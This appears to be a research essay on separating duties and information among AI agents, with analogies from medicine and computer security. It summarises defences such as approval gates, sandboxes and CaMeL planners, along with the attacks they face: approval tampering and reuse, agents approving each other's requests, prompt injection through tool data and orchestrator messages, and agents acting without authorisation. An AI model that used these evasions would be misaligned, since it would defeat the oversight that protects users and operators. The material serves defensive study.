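The experiments suggest that the basic problem in medicine also occurs in AI agent systems. An actor with two tasks often lets one influence the other, telling the people affected about the conflict does not reliably protect them, and the result alone may not reveal what happened. The remedies from medicine apply less consistently to AI agents, because separating two agents is different from separating two doctors.

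| | Two doctors | Two AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Different people, though often with similar training | Possibly copies of one model, with the same weights |
| Knowledge | Neither can forget that a patient might donate | Each starts with only its training and its context, unless they share a memory |
| Employer | Sometimes different organisations | Often one company, which can instruct both |
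| Responsibility | Each can lose a licence or face a lawsuit | Neither has legal personhood or assets |

The most obvious weakness of dividing roles between copies of the same model is that the copies share weights. A second copy may repeat the first one's mistake, whereas a second doctor may notice what the first one missed. Models may also favour their own output. How much the shared weights matter depends on the task. If the danger is that an agent will edit its tests, removing its permission to edit them works regardless of which models the other agents use.

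It is easier to limit what an agent knows than what a doctor knows, because a developer can start an agent that has never seen the sponsorship agreement or the grading tests, and can start another for each new case. This advantage disappears if the agents share memory or can read each other's files. An agent may also guess from its training that a hidden test exists, just as an intensive care doctor knows about transplants in general.

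One might worry less about a single owner in programming than in shopping, because a company that wants working software does not want to deceive itself.

 

When an AI agent shops for a user, the company that profits from a sponsored flight also writes the agent's instructions. If the company adds a second agent to check the first one's advice, it writes that agent's instructions too. The US transplant network had a similar weakness when one board governed both the network and its contractor. A checker that protects the user probably has to answer to someone other than the company.

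Responsibility is the hardest thing to reproduce in AI agents. A surgeon who ignores the ban on declaring a donor's death risks their career, which deters surgeons even when nobody is watching. Genasci Smith and colleagues place their duty of loyalty on developers and deployers because an agent could not pay damages. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful, but it affects the agent only through what the company builds. Ghosh's results show that agents respond when told that somebody will review their work, even without any threat.

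Developers can partly make up for this with controls that a hospital could not impose on its staff. Ghosh ran each agent in a sealed environment, tested a copy of its work after it had stopped, and kept a signed log of its actions where the agent could not reach it. In a scripted demonstration, one change to the transcript on the agent's machine hid two actions from a simple program standing in for a reviewer, but the outside log still showed them.

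### Supervisors who know less

Ambulance crews offer a different medical model for controlling AI. Emergency medical technicians in the United States act on behalf of a medical director, a doctor who is responsible for their work. Written protocols list which treatments they may give and when. If a case falls outside the protocols, they can call for instructions, and if nobody answers, they do only what they already have permission to do. A developer can likewise give an agent a short list of permitted actions, withhold the tools for anything else, and let it ask a human when a task requires an action that isn't on the list. ImpossibleBench includes a simple version of this call for instructions by giving agents the option to flag a task.

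One objection is that a medical director knows more medicine than the technician, whereas an AI system might come to know far more than its supervisors. They could then neither write a sensible protocol for it nor judge an unfamiliar treatment it proposed. Medicine sometimes restrains people who could safely do more than the rules allow. For example, a lifeguard who has learned an advanced procedure may still not attempt it at work, partly because they fear a lawsuit and partly because they lack the equipment. Only the lack of equipment applies directly to an AI agent, and a very capable agent might find a way to get what it lacks.

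Separating roles requires less of the supervisor than directing the work does. The doctor who declares a donor dead has to recognise death and have no stake in the transplant, but does not have to be a better surgeon than the one waiting to operate. Similarly, a hidden test can expose a bad program even if the agent that wrote the program is far better at programming than the person who wrote the test. But that person still has to know what the program should do, which becomes harder as people give agents work they do not understand themselves.

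## Dividing authority among agents

Computer security has a precise definition of the rule that nobody may complete a sensitive action alone. The idea goes back to 1973, when the computer scientist Roger Needham remarked that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one because "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, extend this to any number of keys. If a task needs *n* permissions, a *k-of-n policy* holds when no group of fewer than *k* actors has all *n* between them.

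Paying a supplier might need three permissions: to request the payment, to approve it and to send the money. With *k* = 2, the policy holds as long as no single agent has all three. The table applies the policy to several ways of sharing the permissions among agents A, B and C.

| Who has which permissions | 2-of-3 policy | Can an agent approve its own request? |
|---|---|---|
| A has all three | Fails | Yes |
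| A and B each have all three | Fails | Yes |
| A requests and approves, B pays | Holds | Yes |
| A requests and pays, B approves | Holds | No |
| A requests, B approves, C pays | Holds | No |

The system in the third row satisfies the policy but is still unsafe. If B sends money whenever an approval arrives, A in effect controls the payment. A second policy that covers only requesting and approving, again with *k* = 2, fixes this. Li and colleagues use a similar approach for a firm that buys goods, where the four steps are placing the order, recording the invoice, confirming the delivery and authorising the payment. At least three people must take part, and whoever places the order may not also authorise the payment.

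Checking such a policy gets harder as *k* grows. For *k* = 2, a program checks each actor's permissions in turn, so 1,000 actors need 1,000 checks. For *k* = 3, the obvious method is to check all 499,500 pairs, and for *k* = 6, it is to check more than eight trillion groups of five. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty is rarely an obstacle, because the most common policies require only two actors.

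Their other result concerns permissions granted through roles, such as buyer or accountant. Administrators usually grant permissions this way and write rules like "nobody may be both a buyer and an accountant". A program can quickly check that everyone obeys these rules. But checking that the rules achieve their purpose is also coNP-complete, even if the purpose is only that no single user ends up with every permission. The answer depends on which permissions each role includes, and several roles may include the same permission. If someone later gives accountants the right to place orders, everyone still obeys the rule, but it no longer achieves its purpose. Standard solvers can often do these checks in practice, but someone has to rerun them after each change.

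### Static and dynamic separation

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, distinguish two ways of enforcing separation. Under *static separation*, a person who can request payments can never approve them. Under *dynamic separation*, one person may do both jobs but may not approve a payment they requested. They warn that the static rule may be too rigid for a business and cost more than the losses it prevents. The dynamic rule is more flexible, but the system has to track who did what in each case. The ban in the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act is dynamic, since a doctor who declares one patient dead may still transplant another patient's organs.

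Static separation can fail when a user's permissions change. Li and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who places an order and then changes jobs. He loses permission to order, gains permission to pay, and pays for his own order. He never had both permissions at once, so checking his permissions at any point would have found nothing wrong.

A common standard also lets a system forbid anyone from using two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues point out that this does not separate duties, because a user can request a payment, log out, log back in under the other role and approve it.

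This gap is wider for AI agents because an agent may exist for only one task, and a developer can start a successor with the same instructions under a new name. If the system compares only names, the successor can approve what its predecessor requested. To enforce a dynamic rule on agents, the system therefore has to record who started each one and sometimes treat an agent and its successors as a single actor.

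### Copying authority or dividing it

Li and colleagues assume that having one permission never implies having another. This assumption does not fit coding agents well, because an agent that may run any command can edit files even if its developer has removed its file editor.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, it looks for the smallest groups of participants, human or AI, that can bring it about. In the paper's example, a bank's case handler wants to compensate a client. If the handler has no access to payments, nobody in the system can do it. If the handler has direct access, the handler can do it alone. If a payment reviewer must also agree, it takes two participants.

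Adding an agent to such a system can therefore either *replicate* authority or *separate* it. A second case handler with direct access replicates authority, because either handler can now pay alone. A reviewer whose agreement is required separates it. Both systems have two agents, but only adding the reviewer makes a wrongful payment harder.

*AuthorityLens* applies this to 599 outcomes in three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, under 13 settings in all. Some of the results are:

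| Agent and setting | Outcomes the system can bring about | Outcomes the agent can bring about alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" (almost no confirmation) | 552 | 545 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" with an AI reviewer | 552 | 11 |

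Switching Codex to full access adds only two possible outcomes, but it lets the agent produce 279 others without a second participant. OpenCode's Plan setting is meant for planning and restricts the ordinary way of editing files, but the agent can still run commands, so it can still produce every outcome. Gemini CLI's Plan setting also takes away commands, which reduces the number of possible outcomes to 76.

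To measure how much authority one participant has, *AuthorityLens* gives it 1 point for each outcome it can bring about alone, ½ if it needs one other participant and ⅓ if it needs two, and then averages over all 599 outcomes. When Codex has to ask for approval, the main agent scores

(318 + 279 × ½) / 599 = 0.764.

A subagent that Codex starts also scores 0.764, and the main agent's score does not fall, because the subagent gets a copy of the main agent's authority. In OpenCode, even a subagent meant only for exploring code can do everything the main agent can. By contrast, adding the AI reviewer in Gemini's "Yolo" setting cuts the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because the main agent then needs the reviewer for nearly everything.

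These figures describe what participants could do but don't measure how often they would do it. *AuthorityLens* also counts a reviewer as a separate participant even if it is careless. That is a serious limitation because users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the company was arguing for a setting that asks users less often. But someone who has approved the last thirty requests may not read the next one closely.

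### Jing's four roles

The simplest way to try to stop an agent from acting alone is to tell it to ask first. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to get explicit approval before any dangerous operation. Each model then decided what to do in 150 cases, five times per case. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

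That figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone might grant its own request. It therefore understates how well a model would do with an attentive human at hand. But the models were also inconsistent, with all five decisions on a case agreeing only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Jing's alternative puts four roles between the agent and the computer it works on. The design was inspired by imperial China, where one department drafted orders, a second reviewed them and a third carried them out.

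1. The planner drafts an action. It can submit the action as a structured record, with an operation from a fixed list and the full location of each file, so that the next role does not have to work out what a line of code would do.
2. The policy gate is an ordinary program that applies 17 rules. It allows the action, denies it or asks a human, and it treats silence from the human as a refusal.
3. The executor carries out the action. Before doing so, it checks the approval again and records that someone has now used it.
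4. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. It has no say in whether an action goes ahead.

The agent cannot change the gate, the rules or the log. It also cannot talk the gate round, as it might another AI model.

In Jing's first version, an approval covered only the description of an action. An agent could get the gate's approval to run a file and then change the file, and the executor would run the new contents. In a live test, two of seven such changes deleted a decoy file. Jing then had the gate compute a *hash* of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and had the executor compute it again just before running the file. With this check, the system blocked 90.3% of tampering, up from 61.3%, and ran none of the seven changed files.

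*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents at Amazon that uses the same idea. A human approves the exact bytes of a file of build commands, and any later edit cancels the approval. A developer can also allow one agent to write and compile a program but not run it, and another to run the program but not change it.

An approval should also work only once, because a person who agrees to empty a folder today has not agreed to delete whatever is in it next week. Jing's system at first blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, but all of them once approvals were single-use.

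An approval can go out of date before it is used, even if the file it covers hasn't changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) considers an agent that prepares a software release and then loses its only approval. Comparing hashes would not reveal the loss, because the files are the same. The five models in the paper's tests mostly went ahead without authorisation when nothing alerted them to such changes. The paper proposes approvals that expire and that cover one exact effect. The American transplant network addresses a similar problem by requiring hospitals to reconfirm the decision shortly before withdrawing treatment.

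### How much the four roles achieve

Jing tested the system on 313 cases, which included ordinary work, openly dangerous commands, disguised ones, tampering with approvals and deliberate faults. The main result concerns 117 disguised harmful actions that could run.

| What stands between the agent and the computer | Disguised harmful actions that succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.3% |
| Fixed rules applied to the text of each command | 43.6% |
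| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% |

A *sandbox* limits what any program the agent runs can access. It restricts an action no matter who approved it, so it isn't a form of separation. The sandbox accounts for 23 of the 91 percentage points in the total reduction, and it stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the four roles. If a developer copied only the four roles, nearly a third of these attacks would still succeed.

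The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 7.6% took effect. The close match is partly luck, since the model had not predicted any of the attacks that succeeded. An attacker can also try more than once. If each new disguise had an independent 7.7% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 55% chance of at least one success.

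The drawback was that the system refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The gate allowed all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed work in fewer places. A developer could probably avoid many of these refusals by making the two lists of allowed places match.

The 7.7% is best compared with the 94.7% of disguised dangerous operations that models with only an instruction permitted, though that sample was smaller. The 78.1% for instructions alone covers dangerous operations that were not disguised. Its counterpart appears to be the 23.0% of operations that Jing reports the full system wrongly allowed. Both the 78.1% and the 23.0% count a question to a human as permission. On either comparison, the full system does much better than an instruction alone, but it is less reliable than the 7.7% suggests.

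Jing found four faults in the system, all by running it rather than by reviewing the design. One made the gate deny every request of certain kinds, which looked like strictness. Another made the log lose entries, which would leave an auditor unable to question the missing actions. The log lost nearly 10% of entries when two programs wrote to it at once and 31% when eight did, until Jing made the programs take turns.

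### Agents that approve one another's requests

Jing's gate is a fixed program. If agents approve requests instead, two of them can obey a dynamic rule and still defeat its purpose. Suppose agents A and B may both request and approve payments, but neither may approve its own. If each approves whatever the other requests, every payment involves two agents but none is checked. Jing's tests did not cover collusion, but Jing quotes a warning from Kovrr, which sells risk-management software, that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

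Two clerks could make the same bargain, but each would risk dismissal and have to trust the other to keep quiet. Agents don't face that risk, and they may not even need a bargain, because an agent told to keep work moving may approve whatever another agent sends.

Static separation would prevent the exchange, since A would never approve anything. Ferraiolo and Kuhn object that it is too rigid, but this objection is weaker for agents than for an office, because starting another agent costs far less than hiring another clerk.

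Kovrr also warns that agents with modest permissions can together do something that nobody authorised. For example, one agent might read customer records, a second write summaries of them to a shared folder, and a third email the contents of that folder to suppliers. Customers' details can then leave the company even though no single agent could have sent them. This satisfies a *k*-of-*n* policy with *k* = 3, because sending the data takes three agents, but the policy gives no protection because none of the three has the job of refusing. Requiring several actors helps only if at least one of them can recognise a bad action and would stop it.

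### An orchestrator on both sides

Static separation still fails if one agent controls both the requester and the approver. An orchestrator usually writes each subagent's instructions and decides what information it receives. Suppose it starts one subagent to request payments, another to approve them and a third to send the money. If the orchestrator can get all three to do what it wants, it alone controls payments, although the permissions require three agents, and the policy fails even at *k* = 2. Developers should therefore count the actors that can independently refuse, which may be far fewer than the agents.

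Under the rules in *L3M*, an agent can give permissions to the subagents it starts but never to itself, and a subagent cannot start with more permissions than the agent that started it. Eisenach and colleagues proved these properties for the checks in the code. The rules stop authority from growing as agents start more agents, but an agent that can already both write and run code could still tell one subagent to write it and another to run it. Approval of build commands is the safest exception to this, because only a human can give it. Separating the builder from the runner is optional, and a developer in a hurry may leave it out.

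An orchestrator can also do damage without bad intent, because a checker may depend on it to learn what the user wanted. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a system where only the orchestrator read the user's request. The orchestrator copied out each requirement and turned it into a condition that a program could check. Ordinary code then signed the list, so that any later change could be detected, and checked the final decision against it. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the signed list cut unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%.

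The researchers then added one hostile line that reached the orchestrator before the list was complete. The share of unsafe decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In every unsafe decision under this attack, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. The paper concludes that signing protects the list in transit, but hostile text can corrupt it earlier, during extraction.

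Extra checks before signing blocked every unsafe decision caused by the hostile lines, but also rejected 46% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11% with gpt-oss-20b and 22% with gemma-4-12b. The researchers designed these checks after seeing the attacks, so new attacks would probably get past them more often.

The checker here is like an arbitrator reading a doctor's notes that already contain the mistake. One remedy is to give the checker the user's original request by a route the orchestrator does not control. This helps if the orchestrator has omitted or miscopied something, but it helps less if the same hostile text also misleads the checker.

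### False information at an honest gate

A gate can check only the information it receives, even if no agent controls it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a $100 expense claim that nobody has really approved. The paper defines the *authority cut* as the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim through. The authority cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the rule requires signatures from any two of three people.

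In one experiment, agents saw false claims with invalid proof of approval. Llama 4 Maverick asked to act on 54.2% of them and Nemotron 3 Super on 52.1%, while GPT-5.4 did so on 0.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 on none. The gate was certain to block all of these actions because it is a program that rejects invalid proofs. Such a gate is useful because the developer does not need to know which models are likely to act on false claims.

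In a separate test with Llama alone, the researchers supplied false claims with enough compromised signers to satisfy the rule, and every one went through. A valid signature shows who vouched for a claim, not whether it is true. It may even make the agents less careful. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to act on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when they came with verified authority. The increase for true claims was about as large, so the signature made the model more trusting but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

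Extra signers, like extra members of a donor advocate team, add little protection if they tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they all consult the same faulty record. Zhu and colleagues' authority cut also depends on different actors controlling the signers' credentials. If one orchestrator has all three keys, an attacker needs to mislead only that orchestrator.

Extra signatures can also delay legitimate work. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to go ahead in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true.

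The purchasing example that Li and colleagues use comes from a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson, who had this problem in mind. They argued that a computer usually cannot observe the outside world, so a firm has to give each part of a transaction to a different person. A warehouse clerk who has seen the crates can contradict a false invoice, but an agent that approves a payment after reading the same invoice as the requesting agent cannot. To get a comparable check, a developer would have to connect the gate to something that neither agent can write to, such as the warehouse's delivery records. Zhu and colleagues suggest combining signatures with an independent check of the facts, but did not test this.

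## Dividing information among agents

Limits on authority stop an agent from taking certain actions but do not change its judgments, whereas keeping a fact out of its context does. An agent's output depends on its weights, its context and some randomness. If the context is identical whether or not an airline pays commission, the agent will recommend that airline's flights equally often either way. This is true of any model, while an instruction to ignore the commission works only if the model follows it.

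The guarantee fails if any trace of the fact reaches the agent. A flight agent that has not been told about the commission can still favour sponsors if its search tool lists their flights first.

Hiding a fact from an agent to prevent bias also stops the agent from putting that fact to good use. Suppose a company removes names from expense claims before an agent checks them. The agent can no longer favor the chief executive, but it also can't notice that one person has claimed the same taxi twice. Replacing each name with a code number would solve both problems. The tradeoff is harder to avoid when the agent needs the same fact that might sway it. For example, a doctor who doesn't know that a dying patient wanted to donate organs can't help carry out that wish.

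### The Chinese Wall rule

An analyst who knows one company's secret plans should not advise its competitor. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash (1989) turned this practice of financial firms into a rule a computer can enforce. The rule sorts files by company and puts competing companies into the same class. A user may open a company's files if they have already opened one of them, or if they have opened nothing in that company's class.

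| Request, in order | Already opened | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | Nothing | Yes |
| Bank A | Oil Company A | Yes |
| Oil Company B | Oil Company A, Bank A | No |

The user could have started with Oil Company B, and the system would then have refused access to Oil Company A. Nobody assigns the user to a side in advance, so the system has to record what each user has opened.

A list of roles cannot replace that record. Suppose one analyst covers Oil Company A, another covers Oil Company B, and the second falls ill. A manager moves the first analyst to Oil Company B and removes their permission to see Oil Company A's files. The analyst's new role includes only one oil company, but the analyst still remembers Oil Company A's plans. Brewer and Nash use a similar case to show that the military security model of the time, which gave each user a fixed list of permissions, could not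 express their rule.

They also apply the rule to the person rather than to each program the person runs. Otherwise an analyst could open one oil company's files in a spreadsheet and the other's in a word processor.

The rule can increase the number of analysts a firm needs. A firm with files on five competing car makers needs at least five analysts. If all five choose Oil Company A as their oil client, none of them may open Oil Company B's files, and the firm needs a sixth analyst.

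Information can also leak through a file that two people share. If one analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's file, a colleague who covers Bank A and Oil Company B can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid users to write to one company's files if they can read another's, unless someone has disguised the second company's information so that nobody can tell whose it is. Taken literally, this rule stops an analyst with two clients from writing to either client's files. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later chapter on the rule, reports that Lin found a major flaw in the original proof the same year the proof appeared.

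AI agents avoid some of these problems. A developer can add another agent cheaply, and can remove a client's information from an agent by deleting its context, which is impossible with a human analyst. A successor that inherits no text from its predecessor has no access to what the predecessor read, so it may safely take the competing client, even though a system that approves payments may have to treat the two agents as one actor.

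The rule also has to cover the orchestrator. If two subagents advise different oil companies and report to the same orchestrator, the orchestrator reads about both companies and could pass information from one subagent to the other in the instructions it writes.

### Planning without reading

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions that someone has planted there. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed a defence that splits the agent into two models. One plans and acts but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads that text but cannot act.

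CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this idea. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. The planner sees the user's request and writes a short program that lists every step.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires someone to understand untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the reader. The reader has no tools, and returns only a value such as an email address.
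4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the developer's policies.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. An instruction in the channel to send out bank details has no effect on the plan, because the planner finished it without seeing the channel. But a message could give a false address for Bob, and the reader might return it. The agent would then send the meeting time to the wrong person. A policy against writing to addresses from untrusted sources would prevent this, but it would also block messages to Bob's real address if it came from the same channel.

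The main drawback is that the planner has to commit to a plan before it sees any tool results. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using 112 industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrator divided among four subagents. Giving every agent a planner and a reader cut the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Most failures happened because a tool's result required a step that the plan did not include.

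Sometimes the plan also continued with the wrong data. A subagent that could not find figures for the requested dates might return figures for nearby dates instead. The program used these as if they were the requested figures, because its author had finished writing it before the subagent replied.

Researchers usually test these defences on the AgentDojo benchmark, which misses much of this drawback. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, and they wrote 60 tasks that all do. Their tasks also include helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. An agent whose defence ignores all instructions on web pages will never get past that page.

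According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed none of these 60 tasks with any model. No attack succeeded either, but this is little evidence of security because CaMeL finished no tasks. The set-up may be partly responsible, since CaMeL needs extensive policies for each new set of tools. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) attributes the failures to tasks that go beyond the first prompt. The paper's own system, GAAP, also tracks where data goes but lets the agent work in several rounds. On AgentDojo, GAAP completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

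Another response is to write plans that cover more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Because the planner can't look at the screen, its plans averaged about 40 branches and 41 tool calls, compared with about 4 branches and 5 tool calls on AgentDojo.

Because the whole plan exists before anything happens, Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks every path through it in advance. Suppose a company forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval, and a plan has no approval step. CaMeL would detect this only on reaching the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT would return the path that breaks the rule to the planner before the plan runs, so the planner could add the missing step. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it accounts for loops that would never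 run in practice.

### When agents instruct one another

A planner is safe only when its instructions really come from someone it should trust. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own planner and reader, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

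The database agent and the orchestrator each retrieved the records without their planners seeing them. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into the message that told a third agent what to send. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and added an email to the attacker, even though all three agents had followed the rules.

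Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one source of untrusted text, some user request will let that text influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can request ordinary combinations of the available tools.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The orchestrator tells the third agent to "send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content" and attaches the content as a variable that the planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

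| Model | No split | Each agent split separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separate splits did so by crossing from one agent's data into another's instructions. Multi-CaMeL stopped these attacks and lowered the completion rate for maintenance tasks by only a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

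For the strongest models, the split brought little or no gain in this test, and its drawbacks were not small. It may still help against persistent attackers, who a large public competition found could succeed against every leading model it included. This benchmark used only fixed attacks, so it did not test that protection.

Multi-CaMeL has gaps too. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan runs, and the interpreter can miss a dependency when a value reveals something indirectly, for instance by staying unchanged.

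### Keeping private data in and hostile text out

Amazon's L3M supports two ways of dividing information that don't require a planner to foresee everything. The first protects private data. One agent can read a project's source code but has no network access, while another can search the web but can't see the project. They communicate only by letter. For example, the agent with the source code might ask for recent advances in a training method, and the other would reply with a summary.

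Eisenach and colleagues calculate how much can leak. Let *S* be the source code, *M* everything the private agent writes to the researcher, *E* everything the researcher sends to the outside world, and *Z* the public information. If the researcher can learn about the source only from the letters, and the letters always total *k* bytes, then

*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ *H*(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

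Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, and *H* is the most the letters could reveal about anything. The first step holds because the researcher cannot pass on more about the source than it received, no matter how many web pages it visits.

With *k* = 200, the limit is 1,600 bits. That is far too little for a large program but enough for a dozen 128-bit encryption keys, so the limit caps how much can leak but not how much harm the leak can do. The letters must also have a fixed length, since a varying length would carry information, and the limit must count anything the researcher could learn from their timing. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit. The private agent has to keep its question general to protect the project, which probably makes the answer less useful.

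The second arrangement, a *quarantined reader*, keeps hostile text from reaching an agent. For example, an agent can sort bug reports without opening them. A program gives each report to a new subagent, which has no access to project files or the network and must answer whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and counts any other reply as "unclear".

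Even if a hostile report takes over the subagent completely, it can affect only which of three words the subagent returns, or at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. This is much narrower than CaMeL's reader, which may return a whole email address. But the word can still be wrong, and an attacker who wants a fault to remain unfixed needs only a false "no".

Both arrangements are optional, so L3M lets a developer give one agent access to both the source code and the network. It does enforce a similar rule in one place, container builds, where no stage may use the network after an earlier stage has had access to private source code. Like the Chinese Wall, this rule restricts access based on what was accessed before. Eisenach and colleagues did not test how often either optional arrangement stops an attack.

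### Reviewing in a fresh context

Developers often ask an agent to check its own work, which is convenient because its context already contains everything relevant. The context also contains the agent's reasons for doing the work as it did. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes the check more lenient. They asked ten models to rate actions, such as code changes, for correctness or risk. The same action appeared either as something the model had just done in the conversation or as text from the user in a new conversation.

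Models were often more lenient towards what appeared to be their own work. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction if the change appeared to be theirs. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the model itself seemed to have leaked the document.

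The leniency was greatest for bad work. When GPT-5 judged its own changes in a new conversation, it rated a change that passed its tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it wrote and rated a change in the same reply. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

Developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed set of other models' work, which would miss this. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99% when rating GPT-5's changes, even if the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer who sees such a result may conclude that self-review is safe.

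The effect of telling a reviewer whose work it is reviewing is less clear. Khullar and colleagues found that statements of authorship usually moved a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that such labels do affect scores. They had ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then score one another's choices from 1 to 7. The same choices scored about 0.4 points higher when labeled "your own selection" than when labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

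These results are closer in size than they sound, since a shift of 0.4 is about 7% of a seven-point scale and half a point is 5% of a ten-point one. Both effects are small beside the largest reversals in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, but the label is so easy to leave out that there is no reason to accept even a small effect. Without labels, Chae and colleagues found no general preference for a model's own choices after they controlled for quality and excluded two judges who mostly gave one of two adjacent scores. However, those choices were story ingredients, which carry no writing style. A model may still favour its own prose or repeat its own mistakes in a fresh context, because the weights are the same.

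A stricter reviewer does not necessarily find more errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them in four ways. Song scored each way by combining the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were justified.

| Reviewer's context | Score |
|---|---|
| The work alone, in a new session | 28.6% |
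| The session that produced the work | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The session that produced the work, second review | 21.7% |

Review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the old one, but its small lead over a single self-review could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a significant advantage over the single self-review, but Song withdrew that claim after finding that the ranking changed between runs and that one run's records might not be the model's real output. Reviewers in the old session also wrote in Korean and those in new sessions in English, so any difference between them could be partly due to language.

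Even the best reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors. A fresh context removes one reason to overlook a mistake, but the reviewer must still be able to recognise it. Since a new session is easy to start, it is a sensible default for a second look, but it doesn't replace tests.

### What a fresh reviewer still receives, and what it lacks

A new session doesn't protect the reviewer from earlier text that someone brings into it. Many developers have the first agent write a note explaining its work, and such a note can restore much of what the new session removed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several experiments on this problem in security reviews of code. Shahriar and colleagues told eight models that an earlier analysis had marked a piece of code safe or vulnerable, or gave them similar cues, and all eight were influenced. The cues mainly changed how readily the models flagged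 code as vulnerable, and had less effect on how well they distinguished vulnerable code from safe code. Alexopoulos and colleagues repeatedly refined the descriptions that accompany code changes until 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities escaped automated review.

Removing comments that nobody can verify seems to work better than telling the reviewer to distrust them, as it did in another experiment that the paper cites. One benchmark of 100 samples found that hostile comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the danger probably varies with the model and the attacker's effort.

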